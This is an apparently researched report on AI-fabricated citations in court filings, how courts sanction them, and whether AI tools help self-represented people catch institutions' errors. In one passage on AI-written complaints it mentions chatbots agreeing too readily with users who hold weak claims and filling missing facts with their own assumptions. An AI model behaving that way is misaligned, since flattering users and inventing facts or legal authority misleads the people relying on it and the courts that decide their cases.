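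Without this help, Kjoller would probably not have filed a petition in the appeal court, so prosecutors would have had no reason to answer it with invented cases. He would have stayed in jail until his trial.

### A federal lawyer's invented quotations

Derence Fivehouse represented himself against the US Department of Defense and caught its lawyer using invented quotations. He was challenging restrictions on weight-loss drugs in the military's health insurance programme. Fivehouse is an attorney and retired Air Force colonel who once ran a legal division in a federal agency, so his success is not an example of an ordinary person checking an institution.

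Late in 2025 Fivehouse asked the court to add documents to the administrative record, the file on which an agency based its decision. Rudy Renfer, an assistant US attorney in North Carolina with 30 years' experience, opposed the request. According to *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, Renfer's brief attributed phrases to an appeal court ruling that did not contain them, and cited page 296 of an opinion that ends on page 295. The cases were real, so looking up their names would not have exposed the errors, and Fivehouse had to know or read what the opinions said.

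Even Fivehouse missed some of the errors. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Prosecutor Used Fabricated Quotes in Court Filing* (2026) reports that he had flagged a few misrepresentations and credited the court with identifying the most significant problems. The magistrate judge, Robert Numbers, later found invented quotations from federal regulations as well.

The stakes at this stage were modest. The judge noted that Renfer's legal arguments were valid, even though the quotations supporting them were not. Renfer said that he had gained nothing by inventing support for routine points of law. The errors were also harder to spot because the quotations stated the law correctly, which gave readers little reason to look them up, and someone with no legal training would have had almost no chance of noticing.

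The US attorney's office responded slowly at first. When the judge ordered an explanation, the head of the office's civil division asked for more time because Renfer, who had made the errors, was abroad on leave. The division head also decided that Renfer should write the response himself. In it, Renfer called the errors clerical and said he had filed an unfinished draft by accident, but did not mention AI.

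At a hearing on 10 March 2026, Renfer read a prepared statement that also did not mention AI. He did not admit using it until the judge took him through the false passages. He said that he had accidentally saved another document over his draft on 22 December, panicked and used AI to catch up. The judge did not believe him, because the brief was not due until 30 December and Renfer had filed it on the 23rd. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Lawyer Quits Before Judicial Scolding for AI Brief Error* (2026) reports that Renfer announced his resignation at the hearing. Law360's *Judge Publicly Scolds 'Disgraced' Ex-Prosecutor For AI Errors* reports that the office said it had dismissed him the next day.

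Judge Numbers found that Renfer had acted knowingly. Renfer insisted he had meant to check the text, but the judge reasoned that he had chosen to use AI, that its tendency to invent legal authority was foreseeable, and that he had then hidden its role. The judge publicly reprimanded him but did not fine him, because losing his job had already cost him far more than the usual fine for AI errors. The judge had earlier asked why the whole office should not share responsibility, but punished only Renfer in the final order.

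In November 2026 the Justice Department's internal ethics office disclosed that it had referred two department lawyers to their state bars for possible discipline, according to ABA Journal's *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use* (2026). The names are withheld, but Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026), citing Bloomberg Law, reports that one summary matches Renfer's case. The other lawyer had uploaded documents to a public AI program in breach of a protective order.

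### When only the judge can catch the error

In the order, Judge Numbers asked about the false citations, "what if it had not been detected?" He pointed out that some judges don't have time to check every citation and that many clients cannot afford to have a lawyer read every case the other side cites. A ruling based on invented citations could then deny the losing side a fair hearing.

US judges often ask the winning side to draft an order. Santina and colleagues describe a California case, *Campos*, in which a judge signed an order that one side's lawyer had drafted and that cited cases invented by AI. A false citation in such a draft can gain the court's authority without anyone having to argue for it.

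In *Daghra*, a Michigan case, the government cited a non-existent case against an immigration detainee. The judge found the error but imposed no sanction. Like Dezso Horvath in Canada, the detainee was fortunate that the judge checked. If the judge had trusted the citation, the detainee would have needed access to case law and a way to correct the mistake from inside a detention centre.

The correction protected this detainee but gave the government little reason to check its next brief. Turner's case began similarly. The office withdrew the brief after the judge's warning, but more false citations followed within a week.

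### How the penalties compare

A judge in Kenosha, Wisconsin, sanctioned a district attorney, so prosecutors are not exempt. A few known cases give a rough indication of whether courts treat prosecutors and lawyers for other institutions more gently than defence lawyers and people without a lawyer.

| Who filed the false citations | How they responded | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government lawyer, North Carolina (*Fivehouse*) | Blamed an unfinished draft, admitted AI use under questioning | Public reprimand, dismissal and a referral for possible bar discipline |
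| County prosecutors, California (*Kjoller*) | Denied AI use for months, then admitted that the errors looked like AI | Two refusals to impose sanctions, then a referee |
| Public defender, Sacramento (*Hayes*) | Called it an inadvertent error | $1,500 fine and a referral to the bar |
| Federal public defender, North Carolina (*Simmons*) | Reported the error herself | Permission to file a corrected document |
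| Private lawyer, Los Angeles area (*Noland*) | Expressed remorse | $10,000 fine |

The sharpest contrast is between *Hayes* and *Kjoller*. In *Hayes*, the public defender cited one fictitious case with an invented quotation. The court fined him, reported him to the bar and sent its order to every judge in the district. In *Kjoller*, Nevada County prosecutors gave explanations similar to his for more serious errors, and the appeal court at first did not require them to answer.

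One of these courts was federal and the other state, but California's own appeal courts have been strict too. In *Shayan* and *Schlichter*, they fined lawyers who had blamed false citations on clerical mistakes, and they reported those lawyers to the bar. They did the same in *Campos*, where the lawyer would concede only that AI might have been the source. *Campos* dates from March 2026, after the first refusals in *Kjoller*, so part of the difference may be that judges now take the problem more seriously.

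The two North Carolina cases follow the opposite pattern. A judge in the same federal court let a public defender correct a sentencing document without penalty because the defender had voluntarily reported the AI-invented cases. Renfer, a government lawyer, lost his job and his reputation. Judge Numbers treated his official position as a reason to be more severe.

Whether lawyers were candid explains these outcomes better than which side they were on. The federal appeals court in *Fletcher* fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less had she been more forthcoming. *Kjoller* does not fit this pattern well, because the court refused sanctions while prosecutors were still denying that they had used AI. The court may have accepted their explanation.

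Courts also vary in how they treat lawyers for private institutions. Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* describes a lawyer for the insurer who filed several motions with invented cases and quotations. A Los Angeles judge set the fine one cent below the amount that would have required a report to the state bar. Even if State Farm pays the fine for the lawyer, the sum is trivial for a company of its size.

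Other courts have gone much further. A federal judge in Mississippi removed all four attorneys from a fee dispute between a lawyer and a municipality after finding AI errors in both sides' briefs, according to Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs*. California's state bar suspended a lawyer for a year over citation errors that she denied had come from AI, but she had to serve only 30 days, according to MLex's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse*.

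The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended two immigration lawyers. A suspension can deter carelessness that would hurt immigrants, but the lawyers' other clients then have to find another lawyer, and many people in immigration proceedings cannot find one at all. The government does not have to search for a replacement. When Renfer left the Fivehouse case, another attorney from the same office took over.

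In most of these cases, the penalty fell on the person who signed the brief. But Santina and colleagues report that in *Cassata*, a New York court held a supervising attorney responsible for a subordinate's invented citations, partly because the supervisor did not understand the technology well enough to oversee its use. That approach would suit Nevada County if the referee accepts Maxwell's account of her training and supervision. Punishing only a junior prosecutor would give the office little reason to change how it checks briefs.

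### Penalties for people without a lawyer

People who represent themselves have no licence to lose, but courts can fine them, strike their filings or dismiss their cases. Judges often only warn them. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), however, the Missouri Court of Appeals ordered a self-represented man to pay $10,000 towards his opponent's legal costs, as much as the lawyer in *Noland* paid, because nearly all the cases in his brief were invented. The man was an employer in a dispute over unpaid wages, so a person without a lawyer is not always the weaker party.

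Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court cases with AI-generated falsehoods. By August 2026 it included more than 130 from California, CalMatters reports. Judges there had fined 19 lawyers and self-represented people since the $10,000 penalty in *Noland* the year before, so most of the known filings led to no fine. That count combines the two groups, so it does not show which one judges were more likely to punish.

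The same fine can be a heavier penalty for a poorer person. A $1,000 fine is half a month's income for someone living on $2,000 a month, while many lawyers could earn it back in a few hours. Having a filing struck can also harm a self-represented person more than an institution. Nevada County prosecutors were able to file their McGrath brief three times. If a court strikes a tenant's only response to an eviction claim because it cites an invented case, the tenant may have no time to write another.

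Courts have good reasons to treat lawyers differently from people who represent themselves. Lawyers train for years and owe duties to the court. Judge Numbers held that Renfer should have foreseen that AI might invent legal authorities. Many people without a lawyer do not know this, so the same reasoning would justify a lighter penalty for a first mistake. It would not excuse someone who kept submitting invented cases after a warning, because the opponent still has to pay to check them.

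### What the case databases leave out

Charlotin's database had recorded more than 800 US cases by April 2026, according to Government Technology. It can include only errors that somebody caught, and some people's errors are much more likely to be caught than others'.

Suppose that institutions' lawyers and self-represented people each file 10,000 briefs, and that 100 of the lawyers' briefs and 200 of the self-represented people's briefs contain an invented case. The lawyers have legal databases and catch 60% of the false citations used against them. Their self-represented opponents have no such databases and, together with the judges, catch only 10% of the lawyers' false citations. A list of the briefs caught would then include 120 from self-represented people and 10 from institutions' lawyers. Self-represented people would appear 12 times as likely to file false citations, when they were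 only twice as likely.

These numbers are invented, but real institutional errors have been missing from the database. In November 2025, ABA Journal reported that the database listed only one case involving prosecutors worldwide, in Israel. By then a California judge had found false citations in the Turner brief and raised them at a hearing. The prosecutors' office had admitted that AI caused them and had withdrawn the brief, so there was no sanctions ruling for a researcher to find. A warning to a self-represented person can be missed in the same way.

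This makes penalties hard to compare too. If judges deal with minor errors informally and write decisions only about serious ones, a database of those decisions will overstate how harshly they punish. If judges handle errors informally more often for lawyers they know than for strangers, those lawyers' recorded cases will be the worst ones, and judges could be treating them more leniently even if average fines are similar.

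The recorded conduct also varies too much to compare penalties using simple averages. One filing may contain a single wrong quotation that its author corrects the next day, while another contains 20 invented cases that the author defends for months. A fair comparison would need to match cases by the number and kind of errors, whether the person had made such errors before, how they responded, and whether the error could have affected the result. There are probably too few known cases involving prosecutors to do this yet.

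In the known cases, courts have been inconsistent, and some government lawyers have escaped penalties for conduct that cost others money. These cases do not establish that judges systematically favour institutions. There is stronger evidence that people are unequally able to find errors, because that evidence does not depend on how judges choose penalties. In *Kjoller* it took a specialist non-profit to uncover the pattern, and in *Fivehouse* it took a self-represented plaintiff who happened to be a lawyer.

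### Checking filings from every side

Courts could find out who files invented citations by checking a random sample of briefs, whether or not anyone had complained about them. Researchers would draw the briefs from prosecutors, other government lawyers, private lawyers, public defenders and self-represented people. They would look up every citation and, for a smaller sample, read the cases to see whether they supported the point they were cited for. Reading the cases matters because most of Renfer's brief would have passed a check for missing cases alone.

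The sample would have to be large. If 1% of prosecutors' briefs contained an invented case, a sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them. From that result, researchers could infer only that the true rate was plausibly between 0.5% and 1.8%. To have a good chance of telling a rate of 1% from one of 2%, they would need about 2,300 briefs from each group. Software could do much of the searching, and people would check each apparent error. Including briefs from before 2022 would show how many false citations lawyers produced without chatbots.

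For each false citation, the researchers could then read the rest of the case file to see whether the other side or the judge noticed it. This would show how the chance of an error being caught depends on who filed it and whether the opponent had a lawyer. If people without lawyers caught one false citation in ten and lawyers caught six in ten, the databases would be seriously misleading about who makes these errors. If both groups missed nearly all of them, hiring a lawyer would protect people less than it seems to, and courts would have a strong reason to check citations themselves.

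An experiment could test whether judges punish people equally for invented citations. Several hundred judges would read the same short case file, including the invented citation and the explanation for it, but the filer would be a prosecutor for some, a public defender for others and a self-represented defendant for the rest. Judges who know that researchers are watching may be more careful than usual, so the results would be more convincing if they agreed with a comparison of real cases matched by seriousness and candour.

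## Does AI help unrepresented people check the other side?

Kyle Kjoller's lawyers found the false citations in Nevada County by looking up cases one at a time. An AI assistant could do much of that work in minutes for a defendant who has no lawyer. But most research on AI and self-represented people is about writing their own papers, not checking the other side's. A person who can write a good complaint may still miss an error in the other side's brief, or catch it and still lose.

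### Writing their own papers

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, analysed records of more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions. Self-representation rose from about 11% of cases between 2005 and 2022 to 16.8% in fiscal 2025, much the same rise as Cohen-Sasson found. The number of self-represented cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. The number of cases with lawyers barely changed, so most of the extra cases probably came from people who would not otherwise have sued.

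Almost all the growth came from self-represented plaintiffs, whose cases roughly doubled, while the number of cases with only a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. These figures therefore provide little evidence about whether AI helps people whom an institution has taken to court. The growth was concentrated in areas such as civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, where writing the complaint is a large part of the work. The number of patent and securities cases hardly changed.

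To look for AI directly, Shah and Levy sampled 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. With only 200 complaints in the 2026 sample, the true figure for that period could plausibly be from 13% to 24%. The sample also included lawyers' complaints, so this figure is not the share of self-represented people who use AI.

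AI-text detectors can flag human writing as AI-generated and miss text that AI wrote. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the accuracy test Shah and Levy relied on did not include legal documents. It adds that detectors have wrongly flagged writing by non-native English speakers, and that in one study paraphrasing cut the detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%.

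Pangram flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which partly answers the first objection because it suggests that the tool rarely mistakes ordinary legal writing for AI. Few of those complaints probably came from self-represented people with limited English, so it may make that mistake more often with their writing. If some people paraphrased AI text, the true share would be higher than 18%. The exact share is uncertain, but these flaws are unlikely to explain a rise from 1% to 18%.

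### Whether AI caused the rise

A rise in AI-written complaints does not prove that AI brought more people to court, because some of the people who used it would have sued anyway. Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved it. Everyone gained access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no comparison group without access.

Georgetown Law suggests other causes for the rise in filings. It began in 2021, before ChatGPT, and household debt was growing. In 2025 the federal government also cut back enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, which left more people to sue for themselves.

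Debt is a weak explanation for this rise. People who fall behind on payments usually become defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. The retreat in enforcement could explain part of the jump in 2025, but it came too late to explain the growth in 2023 and 2024.

Self-represented filings also rose around the last major recession. Court figures in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* show an increase of nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013, while Georgetown Law reports one of 42% from 2008 to 2012. Both are well below the recent rise of 79% over the earlier average.

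The evidence from Vermont is more direct. Self-represented filings there rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in fiscal 2024, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*. In nearly all the new cases, applicants asked the court to order the US immigration agency to decide their long-delayed applications. Online guides recommended drafting the petition with Microsoft's Copilot and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to review it. AI suits these cases because the applicant already knows the main fact, how long the agency has taken. AI probably caused part of the national rise too, but nobody has established how much.

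### How AI-written complaints fare

Cohen-Sasson compared the outcomes of self-represented plaintiffs' complaints with and without signs of AI. He identified those signs with a score based on even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words that AI models overuse, rather than with a commercial detector. He concentrated on civil rights and other claims under federal statutes, and on complaints that people had written freely instead of filling in a court form. After allowing for the complaints that scored just as high before ChatGPT, he found signs of AI in 13.9%.

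The flagged complaints cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words against 4.4 in the others. But courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest, and 47.8% ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39.0%. Plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged cases that reached a clear judgment and 8.4% of the others. The flagged group had only 47 such judgments, about three of them wins, so the difference in win rates means little.

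These results do not show that AI made anyone's case worse. Suppose 100 people would have sued anyway, courts would have dismissed 54 of their cases, and using AI does not change those outcomes. Suppose AI also leads another 30 people with weaker claims to sue, and courts dismiss 26 of their cases. The dismissal rate rises from 54% to 62%, but nobody in the original group is worse off, and four of the added cases survive.

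Cohen-Sasson considers this explanation and two others. The other two are that a chatbot may supply legal citations without the specific facts a judge needs, and that it may agree too readily with a user who has a weak claim. Lou and Shin cite research in which models filled in missing facts with their own assumptions 41% of the time. In their own small test, three OpenAI models generally got fewer law exam questions right when the questions contained typos or irrelevant sentences, as a lay person's account might. Those models were small and are now old, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

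Shah and Levy's figures for all self-represented cases are more encouraging. Among cases that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from roughly 20% to 23% and judgments against the self-represented party fell from 19% to 13%, while dismissals rose from 60% to 63%. Outright wins stayed below 1%. Because there were also many more cases, settlements per quarter rose from about 390 to more than 900. Some of those people must have got something they would not have before, though the records do not show how much.

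The poorest plaintiffs may have gained the least from AI. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs who had a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who cannot afford to file, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

### Catching false citations

Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, is suing four universities that rejected his son. He approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations, but none took the cases. He told Law360 Pulse that AI can spot legal errors and improper citations in the other side's filings. He recently defeated part of a motion to dismiss one of the suits.

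Liu and colleagues tested how well AI systems do this job. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements that language models had written about what a case decided, and checked each one by hand. They then ran several models on 390 of these 1,300 items. In the main test, a model could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, and take up to 30 steps per excerpt. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, with similar tools.

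| | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citations found | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Mismatched case names found | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
| Altered quotations found | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Misstated holdings found | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |
| Wrong page numbers found | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| All errors found | 84.4% | 62.8% | 66.9% |
| Share of flagged passages that were errors | 40.8% | 76.1% | 16.9% |

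Search tools made a large difference. Without them, GPT-5 found only 58.2% of the errors.

The perfect scores for non-existent citations make the tools look better than they are, because the researchers invented those citations using names of law reports that do not exist. The Nevada County citations, which paired invented names with real volume and page numbers, were more like the errors in the second row of the table. GPT-5 and Gemini caught every error of that kind too, so a defendant with either tool would have had a good chance of noticing that something was wrong.

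False alarms are a bigger problem. About six in ten of the passages that GPT-5 flagged were sound, as were more than eight in ten of those that Gemini flagged. About a quarter of the citations in the full dataset contained an error, but far fewer would in an ordinary brief, so an even larger share of the warnings would be false. A lawyer can dismiss a false alarm after reading the case, but someone with no legal training may repeat it to a judge.

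The excerpts were also short, with a median of two citations each, yet GPT-5 ran out of steps on 29.5% of them. One brief the researchers collected was 193 pages long and cited more than 1,000 authorities. The newer models now available may well work faster and more accurately, but the free databases still have the same gaps.

### Checking without a paid database

Lawyers filed the original briefs before ChatGPT existed, so nearly all of the citations were presumably genuine, but about a tenth were missing from CourtListener. Many came from Westlaw or Lexis, the main commercial databases, which give cases their own reference numbers. An AI system that treats missing cases as invented will accuse honest opponents of making up citations.

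Liu and colleagues tested three AI tools on 132 genuine citations that were missing from CourtListener, a free database. Gemini wrongly flagged 65.9% of them, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%. In a brief with 50 genuine citations, about five would be missing from the database. Gemini would wrongly flag about three of those five and GPT-5 about one, while Claude Code would wrongly flag about one citation for every two such briefs.

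A false accusation can be harmful. Kjoller's lawyers had looked up the cases themselves, so they could persist with their complaint despite the prosecutors' email. A defendant relying on Gemini and a free database would have had to decide whether to trust the tool.

Free sources also make page numbers hard to check. About a fifth of the opinions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. CourtListener also doesn't show whether a later court has overruled a case. A commercial search can cost up to $100. The experiment did not give any model a commercial database, so it doesn't show how much a subscription would improve the scores.

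Canada has less of this problem. The bodies that regulate its lawyers fund CanLII, a free database with generally complete coverage of court decisions since 2001. One Canadian tribunal said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

### Errors that are harder to find

A search can usually show whether a case exists. To catch a misread holding, the checker must find the opinion, work out what the court decided and compare that with what the brief claims. Lawyers may disagree about whether a holding was misread, but the opinion is available to read, and GPT-5 found most of the planted examples.

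A false summary of a private file is much harder to detect, because the person may have neither the summary nor the file. An asylum applicant who never sees the Home Office's AI summary cannot ask a chatbot to check it. Omissions are the hardest to catch, because they can be found only by redoing the work, as Williams (2026) explains in *From Process to Evidence*.

AI is therefore most useful to people who already have the evidence, as Kémy Adé did with her refusal letter and her application. A nursing-home patient whose insurer relied on nH Predict would first need to get the predicted length of stay and the notes behind it, so a right to see her file would help her more than access to a better AI model.

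### Insurance and benefit appeals

The federal studies cover lawsuits, so they cannot show whether AI-written appeals to insurers or benefits agencies succeed. The court cases closest to benefit appeals are those in which people ask a judge to review a Social Security decision. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of these cases filed without a lawyer fell by 2.3 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. The availability of lawyers may explain some of this.

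Shah and Levy point out that in most lawsuits the plaintiff tells a story, whereas in a review the plaintiff has to find a legal error in an existing record. AI seems to have brought in many more people to do the first task than the second, which involves checking an institution's work.

Appeals to an insurer are less formal, and the main obstacle is that few patients make one. In 2024, patients appealed 115 of every 1,000 Medicare Advantage denials and won about 93 of those appeals. If AI-written letters doubled the number of appeals and the extra ones succeeded half as often, about 46 more patients would win per 1,000 denials, but the success rate would fall from 81% to about 60%. Comparing success rates alone would wrongly suggest that AI had made things worse.

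The other side can also use AI. From the years before ChatGPT to mid-2025, the number of docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded events) in the first 180 days of a case rose by 38% in self-represented cases and by 23% in cases with lawyers. If both sides file more and the judge has no more time, the self-represented person may gain little from writing faster.

### What using AI can cost

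A person who uses AI to check an institution may introduce errors. Oscar Brownfield, a substitute teacher and wrestling coach in Oklahoma, asked a federal court to punish his employer's lawyers for knowingly filing false claims. His AI-assisted motion cited fictitious cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026). Brownfield, who had earlier paid $1,800 for a certificate course on hallucination and ethical AI, was fined $500 by the judge. His employer had asked for $7,000.

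Courts increasingly make users vouch for what AI produces, and some forbid its use. Since June 2026, New York judges have been able to adopt a model rule that covers both lawyers and self-represented people. Under the rule, anyone who uses AI must understand the tool's "capabilities and limitations" and independently make sure that the filing contains no invented material. By signing the filing, they certify that they have done so.

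A lawyer with Westlaw can check every citation, but a self-represented tenant who promises to do the same may have no reliable way of doing it. Williams, who works for a New York appeal court, found no research on whether self-represented people can judge the quality of AI-written legal text. There are also no error rates of the kind anyone would need to understand a tool's limits on a particular legal task.

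Opponents can also obtain what people tell a chatbot. In *United States v. Heppner*, the FBI searched the defendant's home and seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude, according to HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026). He had written them after receiving a grand jury subpoena. They set out possible arguments and defence strategy, and drew on information from his lawyers, according to Cohen & Gresser's *SDNY Rules That AI-Generated Documents Are Not Privileged*.

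Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that prosecutors could use a defendant's exchanges with Claude. Attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with a lawyer, did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer. The work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a case, did not apply either, because the defendant's lawyers had not told him to use Claude.

In the same month, a Michigan judge reached the opposite result for a woman suing her employer without a lawyer. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti held that the work-product doctrine protected her ChatGPT material. According to Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*, he reasoned that AI programs are "tools, not persons", so using one does not amount to handing the material to an opponent.

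The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Heppner had lawyers and Warner was doing her own legal work. Neither ruling binds other courts, but on this reading a person without a lawyer has some protection, while the client of an overworked public defender takes a serious risk by asking a chatbot questions between meetings. For example, someone might tell the chatbot that they missed a deadline through carelessness and later tell the court that they were ill, and the other side could use the chat against them.

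In *Heppner*, the government got the defendant's records with a search warrant, whereas the defence in Nevada County was still trying to obtain prosecutors' AI records about a year after the first false citations.

### Testing whether AI help works

The existing studies compare people who chose to use AI with people who did not, or one period with another. A randomised trial would avoid the weaknesses of both comparisons if it began before people had decided whether to appeal. A benefits agency or insurer could randomly assign everyone it refuses to one of four groups. The first would get the usual letter, the second would also get an independent AI assistant, the third the assistant and their complete file, and the fourth an hour with a trained adviser.

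Independent experts who did not know which group each person was in would then decide which refusals had been wrong, including those that nobody appealed. The main result would be the share of wrong refusals that each group got corrected. If the second group did no better than the first but the third did much better, lack of access to the file would be the obstacle. If only the fourth group did better, people would need human help. The researchers should also count missed deadlines, false statements in the appeals, and appeals against correct refusals.

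The trial would need about 700 wrong refusals in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in corrections from 10% to 15%. If one refusal in five were wrong, each group would need 3,500 people, which a large agency could recruit within weeks.

A smaller experiment could test whether AI helps lay people check court papers. Researchers would plant several errors in a brief and randomly assign lay volunteers to check it alone, with AI and free sources, or with AI and a commercial database. They would count the errors each group found and the genuine citations it wrongly called false.

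Neither experiment would show what happens once everyone has an assistant and institutions respond. To find out, an agency could introduce the assistant in some regions a year before others. If corrections rose at first and then fell back as the agency's lawyers or hearing officers adapted, AI's lasting benefit to the weaker side would be smaller than the early gains suggested.

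## Do legal duties and compensation move the cost back?

An asylum applicant with a good AI assistant still cannot check a summary that the Home Office does not disclose. The law can make an institution hand over such records, prove its claims or pay for its mistakes. Courts have forced some agencies to abandon faulty formulas, and governments have paid victims large sums, usually many years later. There is much less evidence that telling people when AI is used has prevented wrong decisions.

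### Telling people that an institution used AI

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds most federal departments and covers systems that help an official decide as well as those that decide alone. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives the example of a generated summary that an officer uses to judge whether someone is eligible for a programme. The directive therefore still applies when an officer makes the final decision with a system's help.

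Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must publish an assessment of a system's likely impact before using it, explain decisions, and tell people how to challenge them. For systems above the lowest of four impact levels, the department must also announce beforehand that the system will play a part. The government strengthened the rules on transparency and testing in June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

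The directive excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays child benefit, so that agency could run a scheme like the British or Dutch ones without following its rules. A department that breaks the rules answers to the Treasury Board, and the directive gives the affected person no right to compensation.

Kémy Adé's refusal letter disclosed the use of generative AI, but only after the decision, and it is unclear whether the directive prompted the disclosure. Moving2Canada (2026) reports that the department had assessed her against a completely different occupation code from the one in her application. She could see this from the reasons in the letter, so they probably helped her more than the AI notice did. The notice was more useful to lawyers and journalists, who now know that other refusals may contain generated text.

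Britain has a public register of algorithms, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The government made it mandatory for central departments in 2024, by policy, not statute. Open Rights Group and Illingworth both report that neither of the Home Office's asylum tools was on it in October 2026. By then, every asylum caseworker had had the policy search tool for 15 months.

The Home Office also confirmed that it had not followed the government's AI Playbook, and referred to the timing of its pilots. Alsherif and Deen point out that the playbook came out in February 2025, before the full rollout of either tool. According to Open Rights Group's *New report*, officials routinely cite national security when refusing requests for information about AI in the immigration system.

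The European Union's AI Act will have more force because it is a statute with fines. It generally treats AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to assess eligibility for benefits or to help examine asylum and visa applications. Authorities that use these systems will have to provide human oversight and tell people that AI is helping to decide their case.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* dates the final approval of the delay to 29 June 2026. Some other transparency duties, such as telling customers they are dealing with a chatbot, still generally applied from August, according to the law firm Steptoe.

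Public authorities can have even longer to comply. Under the European Union's amending regulation, an agency that starts using a high-risk system in November 2027 has until August 2030, unless it significantly changes the system's design, while one that starts in mid-December 2027 must comply at once. This gives agencies a reason to launch early and means that nobody can yet say whether the duties work.

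### Giving reasons and opening the record

In the United States, the constitutional right to due process can require an agency to explain its decision or hold a hearing. How much procedure the agency owes depends on three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976): what the person stands to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of a wrong decision, and the government's interests, including cost.

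In an invented case, a state agency relies on an AI summary of a nurse's assessment to cut a disabled woman's home-care benefit by $900 a month. An appeal takes five months, so a wrong cut costs her $4,500 before she can get it reversed. Her lawyers ask a court to make the agency send every claimant the summary and the assessment before a cut takes effect, which would cost $15 per claimant. If claimants could use these documents to stop half of the wrong cuts, sending them would be worth the cost as long as more than about one cut in 150 was wrong.

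Paying everyone until a hearing would cost far more. If the agency cut 100 people's benefits and 10 of the cuts were wrong, paying everyone for five months would spare those 10 people a temporary loss of $45,000 in total. But the agency would also pay $405,000 to the other 90 and might never get it back. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before welfare payments were cut off, because people on welfare may have nothing else to live on. It refused to require one for disability benefits in *Mathews*. A woman who needs a carer to get out of bed could argue that her case is closer to *Goldberg*, since her loss would be much greater than $900 a month.

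She would also need to show how often the agency gets these decisions wrong, but the agency holds the records. In *Mathews*, the two sides gave reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions they counted. The 3.3% figure in effect treats unappealed decisions as correct. A court that accepts such a figure will underestimate the value of a safeguard wherever few people appeal.

Some US courts have made agencies disclose their calculations. In 2011 Idaho's Medicaid programme used a statistical formula to cut the care budgets of many adults with developmental disabilities, and refused to disclose the formula on the grounds that it was a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal court ordered the state to hand it over. Experts for the claimants found that officials had discarded most of the records in their dataset as unreliable before building the formula. In 2016 the court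 held that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process, and the state agreed to replace it in a settlement the following year.

A lawsuit in Arkansas exposed a plainer mistake in software the state had started using to set how many hours of home care disabled people received. Lawyers questioned the people responsible for the system and learned that it did not account properly for cerebral palsy, an error that had affected hundreds of people. Neither formula was AI in today's sense.

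These cases are good evidence that access to the record can change what an agency does. Idaho had to stop relying on the formula for about 4,000 people, most of whom could never have tested it themselves. But getting that result took specialist lawyers, expert witnesses and about five years.

Canadian courts have been less willing to examine the tool itself. Karas and Asadi review five Federal Court cases about Chinook, which the immigration department describes as an Excel-based display tool with no AI. In *Haghshenas* (2023), the applicant argued that software had helped decide to refuse a work permit. The court found that an officer had made the decision, and held that whether a decision is reasonable does not depend on whether AI was involved. In *Raja*, the applicant lost the argument about Chinook because he had no evidence that it had made the officer overlook anything important.

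Applicants did better when they challenged the officer's reasons. The court set aside a study permit refusal in *Safarian* because the officer's reasons, which were largely standard phrases, were illogical. In *Khosravi* and *Mehrara*, it found that officers had not dealt properly with detailed evidence about the applicants' study plans. None of the three applicants had to prove that Chinook caused the error.

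This approach spares applicants having to prove something that only the department's records could show. It also leaves the tool unexamined, so a fault in the display could affect thousands of other files. In *Mehrara* the judge cautioned that systematically deleting material generated by processing technology may not be best practice. Without that material, nobody can check later whether the tool failed to display something to the officer.

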